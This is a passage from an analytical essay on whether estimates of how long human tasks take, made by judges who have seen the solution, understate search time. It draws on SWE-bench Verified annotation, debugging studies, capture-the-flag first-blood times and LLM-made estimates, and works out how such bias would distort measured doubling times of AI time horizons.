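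These figures suggest that search is a large part of debugging, but they don't show that its share grows with difficulty. The clearest cases in *DBGBench* point the other way. Participants found two bugs "not at all difficult" to patch and spent about 5 minutes patching each, but the total time was 21 minutes for one and 38 for the other, about four and eight times the patching time. The slowest bug took 88 minutes, including about 40 on the patch, so the ratio was only about 2. That bug was hard both to find and to fix. Three bugs are far too few to establish a trend, especially with a suggested limit of 45 minutes, but they show why a harder task needn't have a higher ratio.

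### Does a small fix mean a short task?

An estimator who has seen the fix may judge the work by the fix's size, which can be misleading. Of the four bugs that participants found very difficult to diagnose, three had one-line fixes and took 58, 65 and 68 minutes on average. The fourth took the longest of any bug, and the developer's own patch for it added 80 lines and deleted 30. That patch changed 110 times as many lines as each of the other fixes, but the bug took only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

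*Improving Program Comprehension and Recommendation Systems Using Developers' Context* (Soh, 2015) reports the largest comparison of patches with logged time. A plug-in for the programming environment Eclipse had recorded what developers on four open-source projects did during each task. Soh matched 1,028 of these recordings to the resulting patches and compared the ranking of tasks by time with their ranking by patch complexity. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tasks that took longest always had the most complex patches, and a correlation of 0 would mean no such tendency.

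Soh measured complexity by how evenly the changes were spread over different files, which had a correlation of 0.16 with time, and by how much the changed code differed from the old code, which had a correlation of 0.27. Removing known errors from the recordings barely changed either figure.

However, neither measure captures the size of the fix. The first is zero for any patch confined to one file, whether it changes one line or a thousand. The second divides by the length of the code, so completely replacing one line can score as high as replacing a hundred. The number of changed lines might predict time better than either measure.

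Time was much more strongly related to how many files a developer opened without changing them, with a correlation of 0.63. *Towards Understanding How Developers Spend Their Effort During Maintenance Activities* (Soh, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) reports that on average 62% of the files a developer explored were not significantly relevant to the final change. Like the web shop's payment logs, those files don't appear in the patch. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since anyone who works longer has time to open more files. Some of the extra files will also have been useful, because a developer may need to read code they don't change.

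Across Soh's four projects, people with more experience changing the same files tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.34), although experience might be expected to make them faster. Perhaps the files that developers return to most often are the most complicated ones. The correlation was negative in the smallest project, but that result is based on only 15 matched recordings.

Even the size of a piece of code can be a poor guide to how much effort it takes to inspect. Researchers who predict where bugs will appear commonly assume that this effort is proportional to the number of lines. *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics* (2025) cites a 2013 study by Shihab and colleagues, who found that measures of the code's complexity tracked effort better than line count did.

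### When the ratio rises, stays the same or falls

The underestimation ratio is 1 plus the omitted time divided by the estimate, whatever the judge leaves out. When the estimate doubles, the ratio rises if the omitted time more than doubles, stays the same if it exactly doubles, and falls if it grows by less. The table gives invented examples of each case, with the ratio in brackets.

| What the judge omits | Time when the estimate is 20 minutes | Time when the estimate is 160 minutes | Slope *k* |
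|---|---|---|---|
| Search that grows faster than execution | 40 minutes (2) | 640 minutes (4) | 1.33 |
| Search in proportion to execution | 60 minutes (3) | 480 minutes (3) | 1 |
| A fixed 30 minutes | 50 minutes (2.5) | 190 minutes (1.2) | 0.64 |

The last column gives the slope *k* of log measured time against log estimated time. If *k* is above 1, the ratio of measured to estimated time grows with the estimated length of the task, and that growth would distort a trend in AI time horizons.

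The first row describes tasks where longer solutions are also harder to find, for example because more choices have to be right before anything works. The second describes a long job made of many small steps, each with its own feedback. The third fits forgotten set-up, as well as search that is unrelated to the length of the solution. If a one-line fix and a hundred-line fix both take two hours to find, the ratio is far higher for the one-line fix. Soh's weak correlations therefore suggest that a judge who relies on the fix could be badly wrong about individual tasks, but they give no reason to expect the ratio to rise with the estimate.

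Sorting tasks by how long they actually took can easily give the wrong answer about whether the bias grows with difficulty. Suppose two tasks take 10 minutes each to execute and two take 40, and within each pair one also needs 20 minutes of search and the other 180. The measured times are 30, 190, 60 and 220 minutes, but a judge who counts only execution estimates 10, 10, 40 and 40. The ratio of measured to estimated time is 3 and 1.5 for the two quickest tasks and 19 and 5.5 for the two slowest, so it seems to rise steeply with length. When the same tasks are sorted by estimate, the ratio falls from an average of 11 for the 10-minute estimates to 3.5 for the 40-minute estimates.

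The ratio could also fall and then rise. Suppose a judge forgets both half an hour of set-up and a search whose length grows with the square of the execution time. The search takes one minute for a 10-minute solution and 36 minutes for an hour-long one. The ratio is then 4.1 for the 10-minute solution, 2.1 for the hour-long one and 5.9 for an eight-hour one. Someone with data only on tasks of up to an hour would conclude that the bias shrinks with length, and would be wrong about long tasks, for which baselines are scarcest. Distinguishing between these cases requires tasks of many lengths with both an estimate and a measured time. METR's timed SWE-bench tasks are among the few that have both.

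## What do comparisons of estimated and measured times show?

When METR timed people on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the estimates were far too low for the easy tasks and about right for the harder ones. A bias that grows with difficulty should produce the opposite pattern. But six tasks is a very small sample, and the estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code, whereas METR timed people who were new to it.

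### What the annotators saw

SWE-bench Verified came out of a 2024 review in which 93 developers with Python experience checked 1,699 randomly chosen issues from open-source projects, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

These developers saw the fix before they estimated how long an issue would take. In the form in its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, OpenAI first asked them to open and get to know the merged pull request, the set of code changes that had resolved the issue. They then read the issue and judged whether it was clear enough to work from. Next, the form showed them the fix and its tests so that they could judge whether the tests would accept other correct solutions. OpenAI asked for the time estimate after these steps, and the developers could go back to the fix while they answered. All the benchmark's time estimates are therefore solution-informed, and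 there are no blind estimates to compare them with.

The question included search time, since OpenAI asked how long an experienced engineer, after a few hours with the code, would need to understand the problem, arrive at a solution and write it. A developer who counted only the typing would have misread the question. Earlier in the form, OpenAI had also reminded the developers that the engineer wouldn't see the original fix, although that reminder was about whether the tests were fair.

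The examples on the form may have had the opposite effect. Developers chose between four time ranges, each with an example that mentioned the kind of change involved. A fix of under 15 minutes might add some assertions to a function, and one of 15 minutes to an hour might be a small change that needs some thought. One to four hours meant rewriting much of a function or editing several files. Over four hours meant an obscure issue that takes a lot of research and more than 100 changed lines. A developer who could see the fix could match it to one of these descriptions without thinking much about how anyone would find it.

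Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the estimates correlate well with the amount of code changed, and that fixes rated under 15 minutes changed only five lines on average. This doesn't prove that the developers ignored the time needed to find the fix, since bigger changes may take longer and judges who hadn't seen the fixes might have ranked the issues in much the same way. However, the three one-line fixes in Böhme and colleagues' debugging experiment took professionals about an hour each. A developer who followed OpenAI's examples might well have rated all three under 15 minutes.

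### Six timed tasks

Kwa and colleagues turned each task's estimated range into a single number by taking the geometric mean of its two ends. They set the top of the last range at 16 hours. They assigned 3.9 minutes to the first range, so its bottom must have been one minute, since √(1 × 15) ≈ 3.9. They then checked the estimates with seven baselines on six tasks.

| Estimated time | Value assigned | Measured times |
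|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes (geometric mean 32.9) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | None |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | Two tasks, 2 to 3 hours each (average 131.6 minutes) |
| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | None |

The underestimation ratio is about 8.4 for the easy tasks and 1.1 for the harder ones. The slope *k* between the two groups is about 0.4, well below 1, so the ratio falls as the estimates get longer.

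The ratio of 8.4 depends heavily on the one-minute floor. Developers answered only "under 15" minutes, and 3.9 minutes is the value assigned to that answer. With a floor of five minutes, the assigned value would be 8.7 minutes and the ratio would be 3.8.

The ratio is higher for the easy tasks whatever floor is used, though. The developers had times under 15 minutes in mind for those tasks, so the ratio must be above 2.2. For the harder tasks they had at least an hour in mind, so the ratio can be at most 2.2.

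Sampling error is a bigger worry. The four easy tasks were a random sample, but their times differ by a factor of ten, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 minutes to 3 hours (a 95% confidence interval, assuming roughly log-normal times). If it were 6 minutes, the developers' estimates would have been fine. The two harder tasks represent 42 in the same range, and METR timed nobody on the 52% of tasks that developers estimated would take between 15 minutes and an hour.

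This small check also contains no clear overestimate. All six tasks took at least as long as the value METR assigned to them. An estimate for a harder task could still have been too high, because a developer who chose "1 to 4 hours" may have been thinking of three and a half, and the ranges are too wide to reveal errors of that size.

### Why the ratio could fall without a shrinking bias

Sorting tasks by a noisy estimate can make the ratio fall as the estimate rises, even when judges are right on average. Suppose every task in a set takes exactly an hour, and judges' guesses scatter at random around an hour. The tasks they put at ten minutes will look badly underestimated, and those they put at two hours will look overestimated. Sorting by measured time can create a false rise instead, as the earlier example with four tasks showed. Some of the drop from 8.4 to 1.1 may come from noise in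 the estimates.

Failed attempts could also have affected the harder tasks more. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for METR's own baseliners, with the same method they use for AI models, and got only about an hour and a half. They think this is too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up. It is still evidence that many people fail at tasks of two hours or more. If METR dropped failed attempts on the SWE-bench tasks, as it did elsewhere, the remaining times for the harder tasks would come disproportionately from people who found the answer quickly.

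The baseliners' skill probably lowers the measured times as well. Most of them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years of relevant experience on average. Kwa and colleagues think they are likely to be much more skilled than the average software engineer. An estimate that was right for an ordinary experienced engineer would then be higher than the baseliners' times, so even when the ratio is near 1, the estimates might be somewhat too low for such an engineer.

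A ratio of 1.1 also doesn't mean that seeing the fix had no effect on the harder estimates, because judges who had not seen it might have estimated five hours for those tasks. They might also have estimated four minutes for the easy tasks, in which case none of the 8.4 ratio would be due to seeing the fix.

### How much context matters

Kwa and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the low estimates on easy tasks. The developers were estimating for someone who knew the code, and METR's baseliners didn't know it.

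This effect was large on issues from METR's own repository, where contractors took many times as long as maintainers. Both sets of times were measured, so an estimator's bias can't explain the difference. The ratio was higher on the shorter issues. Contractors took 14 to 19 times as long on the three issues that took a maintainer 5 minutes, although one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue. On the issue that took a maintainer 20 minutes, the contractor took less than six times as long.

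If measured against the contractors' times, a judge who predicted every maintainer's time perfectly would seem to have underestimated the 5-minute issues by a factor of about 16 and the 20-minute issue by a factor of about 6. This is the same pattern as in SWE-bench Verified, even though this judge's estimates have no bias.

The evidence that the gap shrinks on longer issues comes from a single issue. The contractor's solution to it still needed changes, so the real gap on that issue is probably larger. Another issue took a maintainer almost four hours, but no contractor's time is available for comparison. These data don't show whether the gap keeps shrinking on issues that take even a maintainer half a day.

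The effect of context should be smaller in SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI's imagined engineer has had only a few hours with the code and a maintainer may have had years. But it wouldn't have to be large to explain the gap between measured and assigned times. If each newcomer spent half an hour getting to know the code, removing that time would cut the two averages to about 3 and 102 minutes, both slightly below the assigned values. Half an hour can't be right for everyone, because one person finished an easy task in 8 minutes, but it could be roughly right for the slower ones. Even on METR's tasks, which need relatively little context, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding.

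Context made less difference when people only had to judge a finished solution. Maintainers and contractors both scored AI models' attempts at the repository issues as if reviewing a colleague's code. Contractors averaged 8 minutes per attempt and maintainers averaged 3.5, a ratio of about 2.3. Reviewing is a different job from fixing, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that outsiders who read a fix encounter only part of the difficulty they would have in producing it. The developers who estimated times for OpenAI were mostly in a similar position, reading fixes to projects they may not have worked on.

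### The same answer with a longer search

Kwa and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes close to changing only the search time. In one of METR's tasks, people search a collection of documents to find how many tasks the best AI agent in a particular report completed. The answer is four. For a second version, the researchers renamed the folders with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names such as "final", and no longer told people which report to look in.

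Baseliners took 24 minutes on the original version and 53 minutes on the scrambled version. Both versions had the same answer, so someone who judged the task by its answer would have had no reason to estimate different times for them. Someone who also opened the folders would probably have noticed the difference and allowed for it.

Nobody estimated the times for these two versions, so the experiment doesn't measure the bias. It does show that tasks with the same solution can take very different amounts of time. It also avoids the problem with comparing maintainers and contractors, because the same kind of people worked on both versions.

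### When there is no baseline to check against

The estimates that most need checking can't be compared with measured times, because METR uses an estimate when too few people succeed at a task. In its original study, all the estimated tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that ranged from one minute to 30 hours. In the more recent data that Fithian analysed, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, even though METR typically collected about four timed attempts per task.

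Estimates that are accurate for tasks people finish may be less accurate for tasks they fail to finish. People sometimes fail because the solution is hard to find, so the search is long even though the solution may look no harder than any other. A comparison limited to completed tasks would leave out some of the cases where an estimator who had seen the solution was most likely to be wrong.

METR checked that a person could complete every task at least once, but many of those successes came from its own staff or from attempts under different rules. Estimates based on such attempts have an advantage over SWE-bench Verified's because the person had to search for the answer. However, METR staff may know the kind of task well and finish it sooner than a contractor would, so the estimate could be too low even if nobody involved had seen the solution.

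Some of these values could also be too high. The HCAST contributor's task may be an example, since METR lists a longer time for the task's easy version than for its hard one.

For the seven machine learning tasks in the RE-Bench collection, METR fixed the time instead of estimating or measuring it. People had eight hours to do as well as they could, and the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours became the pass mark for AI models. This avoids guessing how long a task takes, but the pass mark depends on how good those people were, and they were allowed to use AI tools.

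### Cybersecurity and the fastest team

Researchers who measure AI models' hacking ability have also used "first blood" times from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The first-blood time is how long the first successful team took. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used first-blood times from a benchmark called Cybench as the main anchor for estimating how long other competition tasks take.

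First-blood times come from people who had to find the answer themselves, but they record only the fastest search. In the model where each approach has a one-in-ten chance of working, the average solver needs 155 minutes. If ten teams work independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them tries the right approach first and finishes in 20 minutes, which is the execution time. A first-blood time can therefore leave out almost as much of the search as an estimate by a judge who looks only at the solution.

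Peters agreed with a commenter that first-blood times reflect the fastest group rather than a typical expert, and thought this could be a significant reason his time horizons were so much shorter than METR's. His best models had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes, while Kwa and colleagues measured about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 on their own tasks. The two sets of tasks also test different skills, so the human times can't explain the whole gap.

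If the first-blood times were too low, they would have distorted the data on long tasks most. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters notes that all the data on longer tasks in his first study came from competitions, and that his human times had relied heavily on help from AI models. He and Jack Payne planned to add tasks based on real vulnerabilities and to pay a security expert for time estimates, which they would reconcile with first-blood times where these existed.

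That last step could bring some of the problem back. If the expert says two hours and the fastest team took 20 minutes, moving the estimate towards 20 minutes makes it a worse guide to how long a typical professional would take. The adjustment would help only if the researchers first worked out how much faster the winning team usually is than everyone else.

This work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Australia, and to a larger study in 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study applied METR's method to 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered professionals paid work on tasks matched to their skills and said they would contribute "real-world time data". This suggests that the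 study timed at least some of them as they did the tasks, which would be a clear improvement on using first-blood times.

However, each of the ten people would have had to complete about 29 different tasks to give all 291 tasks even one baseline. That isn't impossible, since many of the tasks in Peters's earlier study took a few minutes or less, but the longer ones would have been expensive. Some of the study's human times may therefore be estimates, and their accuracy would depend on what the experts could see when estimating.

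Security tasks often come with a written walkthrough, and an exploit can look obvious once someone has pointed out the flaw. The press report and the recruitment notice don't mention whether the experts read walkthroughs before estimating, whether access to solutions was randomised, or how the estimates compared with timed work. OpenAI didn't randomise access in its annotation either, since every developer saw the fix. Sam and colleagues did randomise access to the answers, but they asked teachers how many students would get an exam question right, not how long it would take them.

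## Do AI models that estimate human task times share the bias?

Researchers increasingly ask language models, instead of people, to estimate how long a task would take a person. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's estimate drops when the prompt includes the solution. The errors researchers have found so far are mostly overestimates, but the checks against recorded times used prompts without the solution.

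Researchers use models to estimate task times because timing people on so many tasks would be too expensive. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the company's own model, Claude, read 100,000 conversations with users and estimated how long each job would take a professional without AI. The average was 1.4 hours. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) adds that studies that make people work without AI are getting more expensive because people lose more by going without it. METR instead had a model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent. In *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers human task times from AI models' successes and failures, researchers asked two models for direct estimates to test whether their own method was more accurate.

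| Estimates | What the model saw | What researchers compared them with |
|---|---|---|
| *BRIDGE*, software issues | The issue report | Time ranges chosen by human annotators |
| *BRIDGE*, security puzzles | The puzzle's description and difficulty label | The fastest team's time |
| Anthropic, validation | The title and description of a software task | Time that developers had tracked |
| Anthropic, main study | The whole conversation, with the finished work | No human times |
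| METR | A condensed transcript, with the code changes | 34 human estimates |

### Estimates from the description alone

*BRIDGE* had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read software issues from SWE-bench Verified without the fixes and estimate separate times for investigating, implementing and testing. The prompt included a warning that a one-line fix might still need a lot of investigation, and an instruction to lean slightly high when unsure because engineers typically underestimate. The models' estimates bunched together and separated the longer tasks poorly. However, the annotators who supplied the comparison times had seen the fixes, so a model that disagreed with them could have been closer to the true time.

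Both models put the security puzzles in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Even a good estimator would have overestimated somewhat, because the prompt asked about an experienced person working alone, whereas the recorded times are first-blood times (how long it took until someone in the competition first solved the puzzle).

Anthropic had better data for testing this, a set of 1,000 tasks from open-source projects with both the developers' estimates and the time they eventually logged. On a log scale, the developers' estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the logged times. The correlation was 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had much less information about the projects. Giving Claude ten examples with their true times raised its correlation only to 0.48 and made it slightly worse at ranking the tasks. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long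 ones, and its estimates tended to be too high overall.

Underestimating the long tasks sounds like a bias that grows with difficulty. But Claude hadn't seen any solutions, and any uncertain estimator will do this if its guesses stay near the average. Let *b* be the slope of log estimated time against log measured time, the reverse of the slope *k*. The two slopes are linked by the correlation *r*:

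*b* × *k* = *r*²

If *k* is 1, the ratio of measured to estimated time doesn't grow with the estimate, but the estimates are still severely compressed. With a correlation of 0.46, *b* is then about 0.21, so a task that really takes ten times as long gets an estimate only about 1.6 times as high. For *k* to be above 1, the logged times would have to be more than 2.2 times as spread out as Claude's estimates, measured by the standard deviation of their logarithms. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether they were.

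### Estimates with the finished work in view

In Anthropic's main study, Claude instead read a whole conversation and estimated how many hours a competent professional would need for the work Claude had done in it, given the necessary skills, tools and background information. Claude had therefore seen the solution when it made these estimates, but the check against logged times tested estimates made from a short description alone. Claude's tendency to guess too high from a short description might disappear, or reverse, when it can read the finished work.

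Rewording the prompt made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. This doesn't rule out bias from seeing the solution, because every version showed Claude the finished work. Anthropic used medians to limit the effect of strange estimates, noting that Claude put a few programming tasks at several years.

Estimates like these can end up in claims about what AI can do. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes a later analysis in which Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks estimated to take 3.5 hours when requests were sent through Anthropic's programming interface. In ordinary chats, where users can correct Claude as they go, the figure was about 19 hours. If every estimate were half the task's true length, both thresholds should be twice as high.

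METR deliberately excluded some of the search from its estimates. GPT-4o condensed each transcript but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would need to produce only the successful output. Work that the user rejected or abandoned counted as zero, and so did the time the agent spent fixing its own bugs. If a coding agent working on the web shop's double charge had blamed the payment provider and been told to try again, that attempt would have counted as zero. Excluding the agent's mistakes makes sense if a person wouldn't have made them, but a person would have made some of their own, and METR didn't instruct GPT-5 to allow for those.

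Even so, GPT-5 gave longer times than people did in most of the 34 comparisons. METR suggests that its staff are faster than a typical engineer at the work they specialise in, and that GPT-5 often assumed a task had succeeded when the user had given up. The comparison can't reveal a bias that people and models share, because the people had seen the finished work too. Four staff members judged 26 of their own sessions, and one judged eight others from the resulting code changes and issues. If seeing the result had halved both the people's estimates and GPT-5's, the two sets would have agreed just as well.

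That also makes METR's correlation of 0.83 less impressive than it looks. It measures agreement with people's guesses, whereas the 0.46 from Anthropic's check, which METR presents alongside it, measures agreement with logged time.

GPT-5 may have relied on the amount of code, although the prompt told it to consider complexity as well. For one staff member, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in that day's estimated time. As with the SWE-bench annotators, this doesn't prove that the estimates left out the time spent finding the solution.

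METR also reports that GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones. This figure doesn't show whether they were too high or too low. If two tasks each take an hour, estimates of 20 minutes and 180 minutes are both wrong by a factor of three, but only the first is an underestimate. Averaging the signed logarithms of the ratios would show whether the estimates were too high or too low overall. But estimates that are three times too high for short tasks and three times too low for long ones can average out to no error. To find a bias that grows with task length, researchers would have to report signed errors separately for short and long tasks.

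### Whose time does the model imagine?

A model's estimate depends heavily on who is supposed to do the work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol how long tasks would take the model itself, a frontier AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable estimated that the human would take about four times as long as Fable itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the answers by only about 3%.

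The gap also depended on the length of the task. Neither model estimated that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but on long ones both estimated that they would be about ten times as fast. In an extreme case, rewriting LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code, Fable estimated eight hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person, roughly two years of full-time work. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the human estimates could be too high or too low.

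When the models estimated how long a task would take a human, they occasionally named the person who had originally done the work, so they may sometimes be recalling how long a famous project took rather than judging the task. Leaving the solution out of the prompt also doesn't guarantee a blind estimate, because the model may have learned the solution in training.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-5's forecasts of its own running time were typically about six times too long. This is no reason to think its estimates of human task times are too long, because a model could make the same error by giving a reasonable human time for a job it finishes in seconds.

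### Exam questions with the answer supplied

The closest thing to evidence of the bias in models comes from a study in which they rated the difficulty of exam questions, not the time needed. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models questions with the correct answers and compared their difficulty ratings with real students' results. The ratings fell in a narrow range and made the questions look too easy. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5's difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.34 with the students', compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

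This looks like the curse of knowledge, and Li and colleagues call it that, but they use the term for more than the effect of seeing the answer. Models often easily solve questions that students find hard, even without being given the answer. The low ratings could therefore come from the answer in the prompt or from the model's own ability, and the study can't separate the two because every prompt included the answer.

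In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admissions test into easy, medium and hard. All the models struggled to recognise the hard questions, and the advanced GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models treat most questions as easy. Three researchers worked on both papers and the questions seem to overlap, so this support is not fully independent.

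If a model's ability causes the bias, hiding the solution will help less as models improve, because a more capable model can immediately work out how to fix the double charge without seeing the merged line in its prompt.

### Would a model err for the same reasons as a person?

The students who solved anagrams seem to have wrongly judged the puzzles easy because they had solved them quickly. A model has much less access to its own effort. Garikaparthi asked models how long they had just taken, and GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it about 8. Li and colleagues found that models were barely better than chance at predicting which questions they would get wrong. A model with little feeling of ease can't easily be misled by it or lose it as a cue. The trend that Wang and colleagues describe counts against this argument, though, because it suggests that a model's ability somehow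 affects its ratings, even if the model can't report on that ability.

Forgetting the wrong paths seems more likely to carry over to models. Published code and papers mostly record what worked, so a model's training data may contain far more finished fixes than accounts of the time people spent on failed attempts. The data will also include people's time estimates, some from people who already knew the answer, and the model could have learned their bias. On the other hand, the data includes plenty of complaints about time zone bugs, so seeing the web shop's fix might raise a model's estimate, as it might an engineer's. These are guesses about training, and none of the studies above tests them.

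A simple, direct test would be to give a model the same issue twice, once with the fix and once without, and ask how long the same imagined engineer would need. The model can start each time in a fresh session with no memory of the other version, which is impossible with a human judge. Running both versions ten times for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified would take 10,000 short requests. Because extra text might change the answer by itself, a third version could include an unrelated code change of similar length. Newly written issues would be safer than public ones, whose fixes the model may have memorised.

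Dividing the model's blind estimate by its informed one would measure the size of its bias. If the ratio were near 1, researchers could show the model the fix without worrying much about this bias, although the estimates might still be wrong for other reasons. If the ratio were well above 1, and higher for the issues that took people longest, the informed estimates would understate long tasks the most. A ratio below 1 would mean that the fix made the work look longer. None of these results would show whether human annotators have the bias, since either the model or the annotators could have it without the other.

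## How would the bias change a measured capability trend?

A bias in task-time estimates changes the measured speed of AI progress only if the estimates are off by a different factor for tasks of different lengths. Suppose every task takes twice as long as its estimate. A model with a measured horizon of one hour then has a true horizon of two hours, and a later model with a measured horizon of two hours has a true horizon of four. Both measured horizons are too short, but the true horizon also doubles between the two models, so the measured doubling time is correct.

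If the underestimation ratio grows with task length, later models' horizons are underestimated more than earlier models', and progress is faster than it looks. If the ratio shrinks with task length, progress is slower than it looks. We can use the slope *k* to calculate how much faster or slower.

### From task times to doubling times

Call the estimated time *t* and the time people really need *T*, and suppose that for every task

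log *T* = *a* + *k* log *t*

When *k* is 1, every estimate is off by the same factor, e^*a*. With estimated times, METR's formula for a model with horizon *h* is

success probability = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

To see what the true times would have given, solve the first equation for log *t* and put the result into the second:

success probability = σ((β/*k*)(*a* + *k* log *h* − log *T*))

This has the same form as METR's formula, with a steepness of β/*k* and a true horizon *H* given by

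log *H* = *a* + *k* log *h*

So the curve fitted to the estimates is *k* times as steep as the true one. When we compare two models, *a* cancels, and each apparent doubling of the horizon is really *k* doublings. Therefore

true doubling time = estimated doubling time / *k*

For example, suppose the best models' horizon seems to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If *k* is 1.25, there were really five doublings of 3.2 months each. That would only require the underestimation ratio to be twice as high for 16-hour tasks as for one-hour tasks. If *k* is 0.8, there were only 3.2 doublings, and each took five months.

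The change in steepness also affects how reliable a model seems. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for an 80% success rate is four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If the gap were fivefold on estimated times and *k* were 1.25, it would be about 7.5-fold on actual times. The model would then be dependable only on tasks that are shorter, relative to its 50% horizon, than the estimates suggest.

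### Random errors also distort the trend

Noisy estimates can push *k* below 1, and so exaggerate progress, even when they are right on average, as in the earlier example where every task took an hour.

How much this matters depends on how varied the tasks are. If the errors are independent of the true times and both have bell-shaped distributions on a log scale, then

*k* = variance of log true times / (variance of log true times + variance of log errors)

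If a typical error is a factor of two in either direction, and a typical task also differs from the collection's average by a factor of two, *k* is 1/2 and the horizon seems to double twice as fast as it does. With the same error but tasks that typically differ from the average by a factor of 16, or four doublings, *k* is 16/17 and the horizon seems to double only about 6% faster than it does. METR's original tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which limits how much this kind of error distorts its trend. SWE-bench Verified is much more vulnerable, because all but three of its 500 tasks have estimates of four hours or less.

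Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's time by a random factor to see how far their forecasts would move. This tests the effect of independent errors, but not of an error that all the long tasks share. METR's confidence intervals have the same limitation. They come from repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks, so if the estimates for all the long tasks are too low, every sample will contain the same error.

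### When the slope changes along the way

A single *k* may not fit all task lengths. If so, the relevant *k* is the one for tasks about as long as current models' horizons.

In the earlier example, the judge forgets both half an hour of set-up and a search that grows with the square of the execution time, so tasks estimated at 10 minutes, 1 hour and 8 hours really take about 41 minutes, 2.1 hours and 47 hours. The value of *k* is about 0.63 between the first two tasks and about 1.5 between the last two. If the estimated horizon doubled every four months throughout, the graph would show a straight line even though progress had sped up. The true doubling time would be 6.4 months up to the one-hour estimate and 2.7 months after it.

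The steepness of the fitted curves is a partial check. In this example, it should more than double as models move from the first range to the second, unless something about the models cancels the change. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compares trends on different benchmarks, found that the steepness on METR's own tasks was about the same for weaker and stronger models. This is some evidence against a large change in *k* over the task lengths those models could handle. But most of METR's shorter tasks have measured times, so they should show little distortion anyway, and the models compared had horizons of around 100 minutes or less.

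Fithian's finding that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI is a separate complication. It could hold even if every human time were exactly right, so correcting the estimates wouldn't remove it.

### Timed short tasks and estimated long ones

METR relies on estimates mostly for its long tasks, so a bias would start to matter only when models' horizons get long enough. Suppose the best horizon seems to rise from 15 minutes to 16 hours in 24 months. That is six doublings, or one every four months. If the 15-minute tasks are timed correctly but the 16-hour tasks really take 32 hours, there were seven doublings, or one about every 3.4 months. If the long tasks take only eight hours, there were five doublings, or one every 4.8 months.

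These figures use only the first and last models, but fitting a line through all the models gives a similar result. With a new model every four months, and horizons of 8 and 16 hours for the last two, doubling both horizons shortens the fitted doubling time from 4 months to 3.4. Doubling only the last horizon shortens it to 3.6.

The same error matters much less over a longer history. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, at two seconds. Going from two seconds to 16 hours takes almost 15 doublings, so an error that adds one more would shorten the average doubling time by only about 6%. If a trend covers only the rise from 4 hours to 16, and the error affects only the last point, two doublings become three and the doubling time falls by a third. The error therefore most easily distorts the short, recent trends that people use to argue that progress has sped up.

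If the estimates for long tasks are all off by the same factor, the error stops affecting the trend once all the models being compared have horizons in that range. For example, if the estimates are half the true times, a measured rise from 16 to 32 hours is really a rise from 32 to 64, which is still one doubling. The error would look like a temporary change of pace as models' horizons pass from timed tasks to estimated ones. Estimates that are too low would create an apparent slowdown, and estimates that are too high would create an apparent speedup.

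In practice, the change would be gradual because a model's horizon depends on its results across all the tasks. On METR's tasks, each doubling of length typically cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8, so a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at about 35% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Wrong times for tasks longer than a model's horizon can therefore still shift its fitted horizon.

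### The fast trend on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. They suspect that the annotators' low estimates for the easy issues explain part of the difference. Weaker models mostly solve easy issues, so underestimating the times for those issues would shorten the weaker models' measured time horizons and make the growth from weaker to stronger models look too fast.

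The horizons of the six models that they tested on both sets fit this explanation.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 7.2 |
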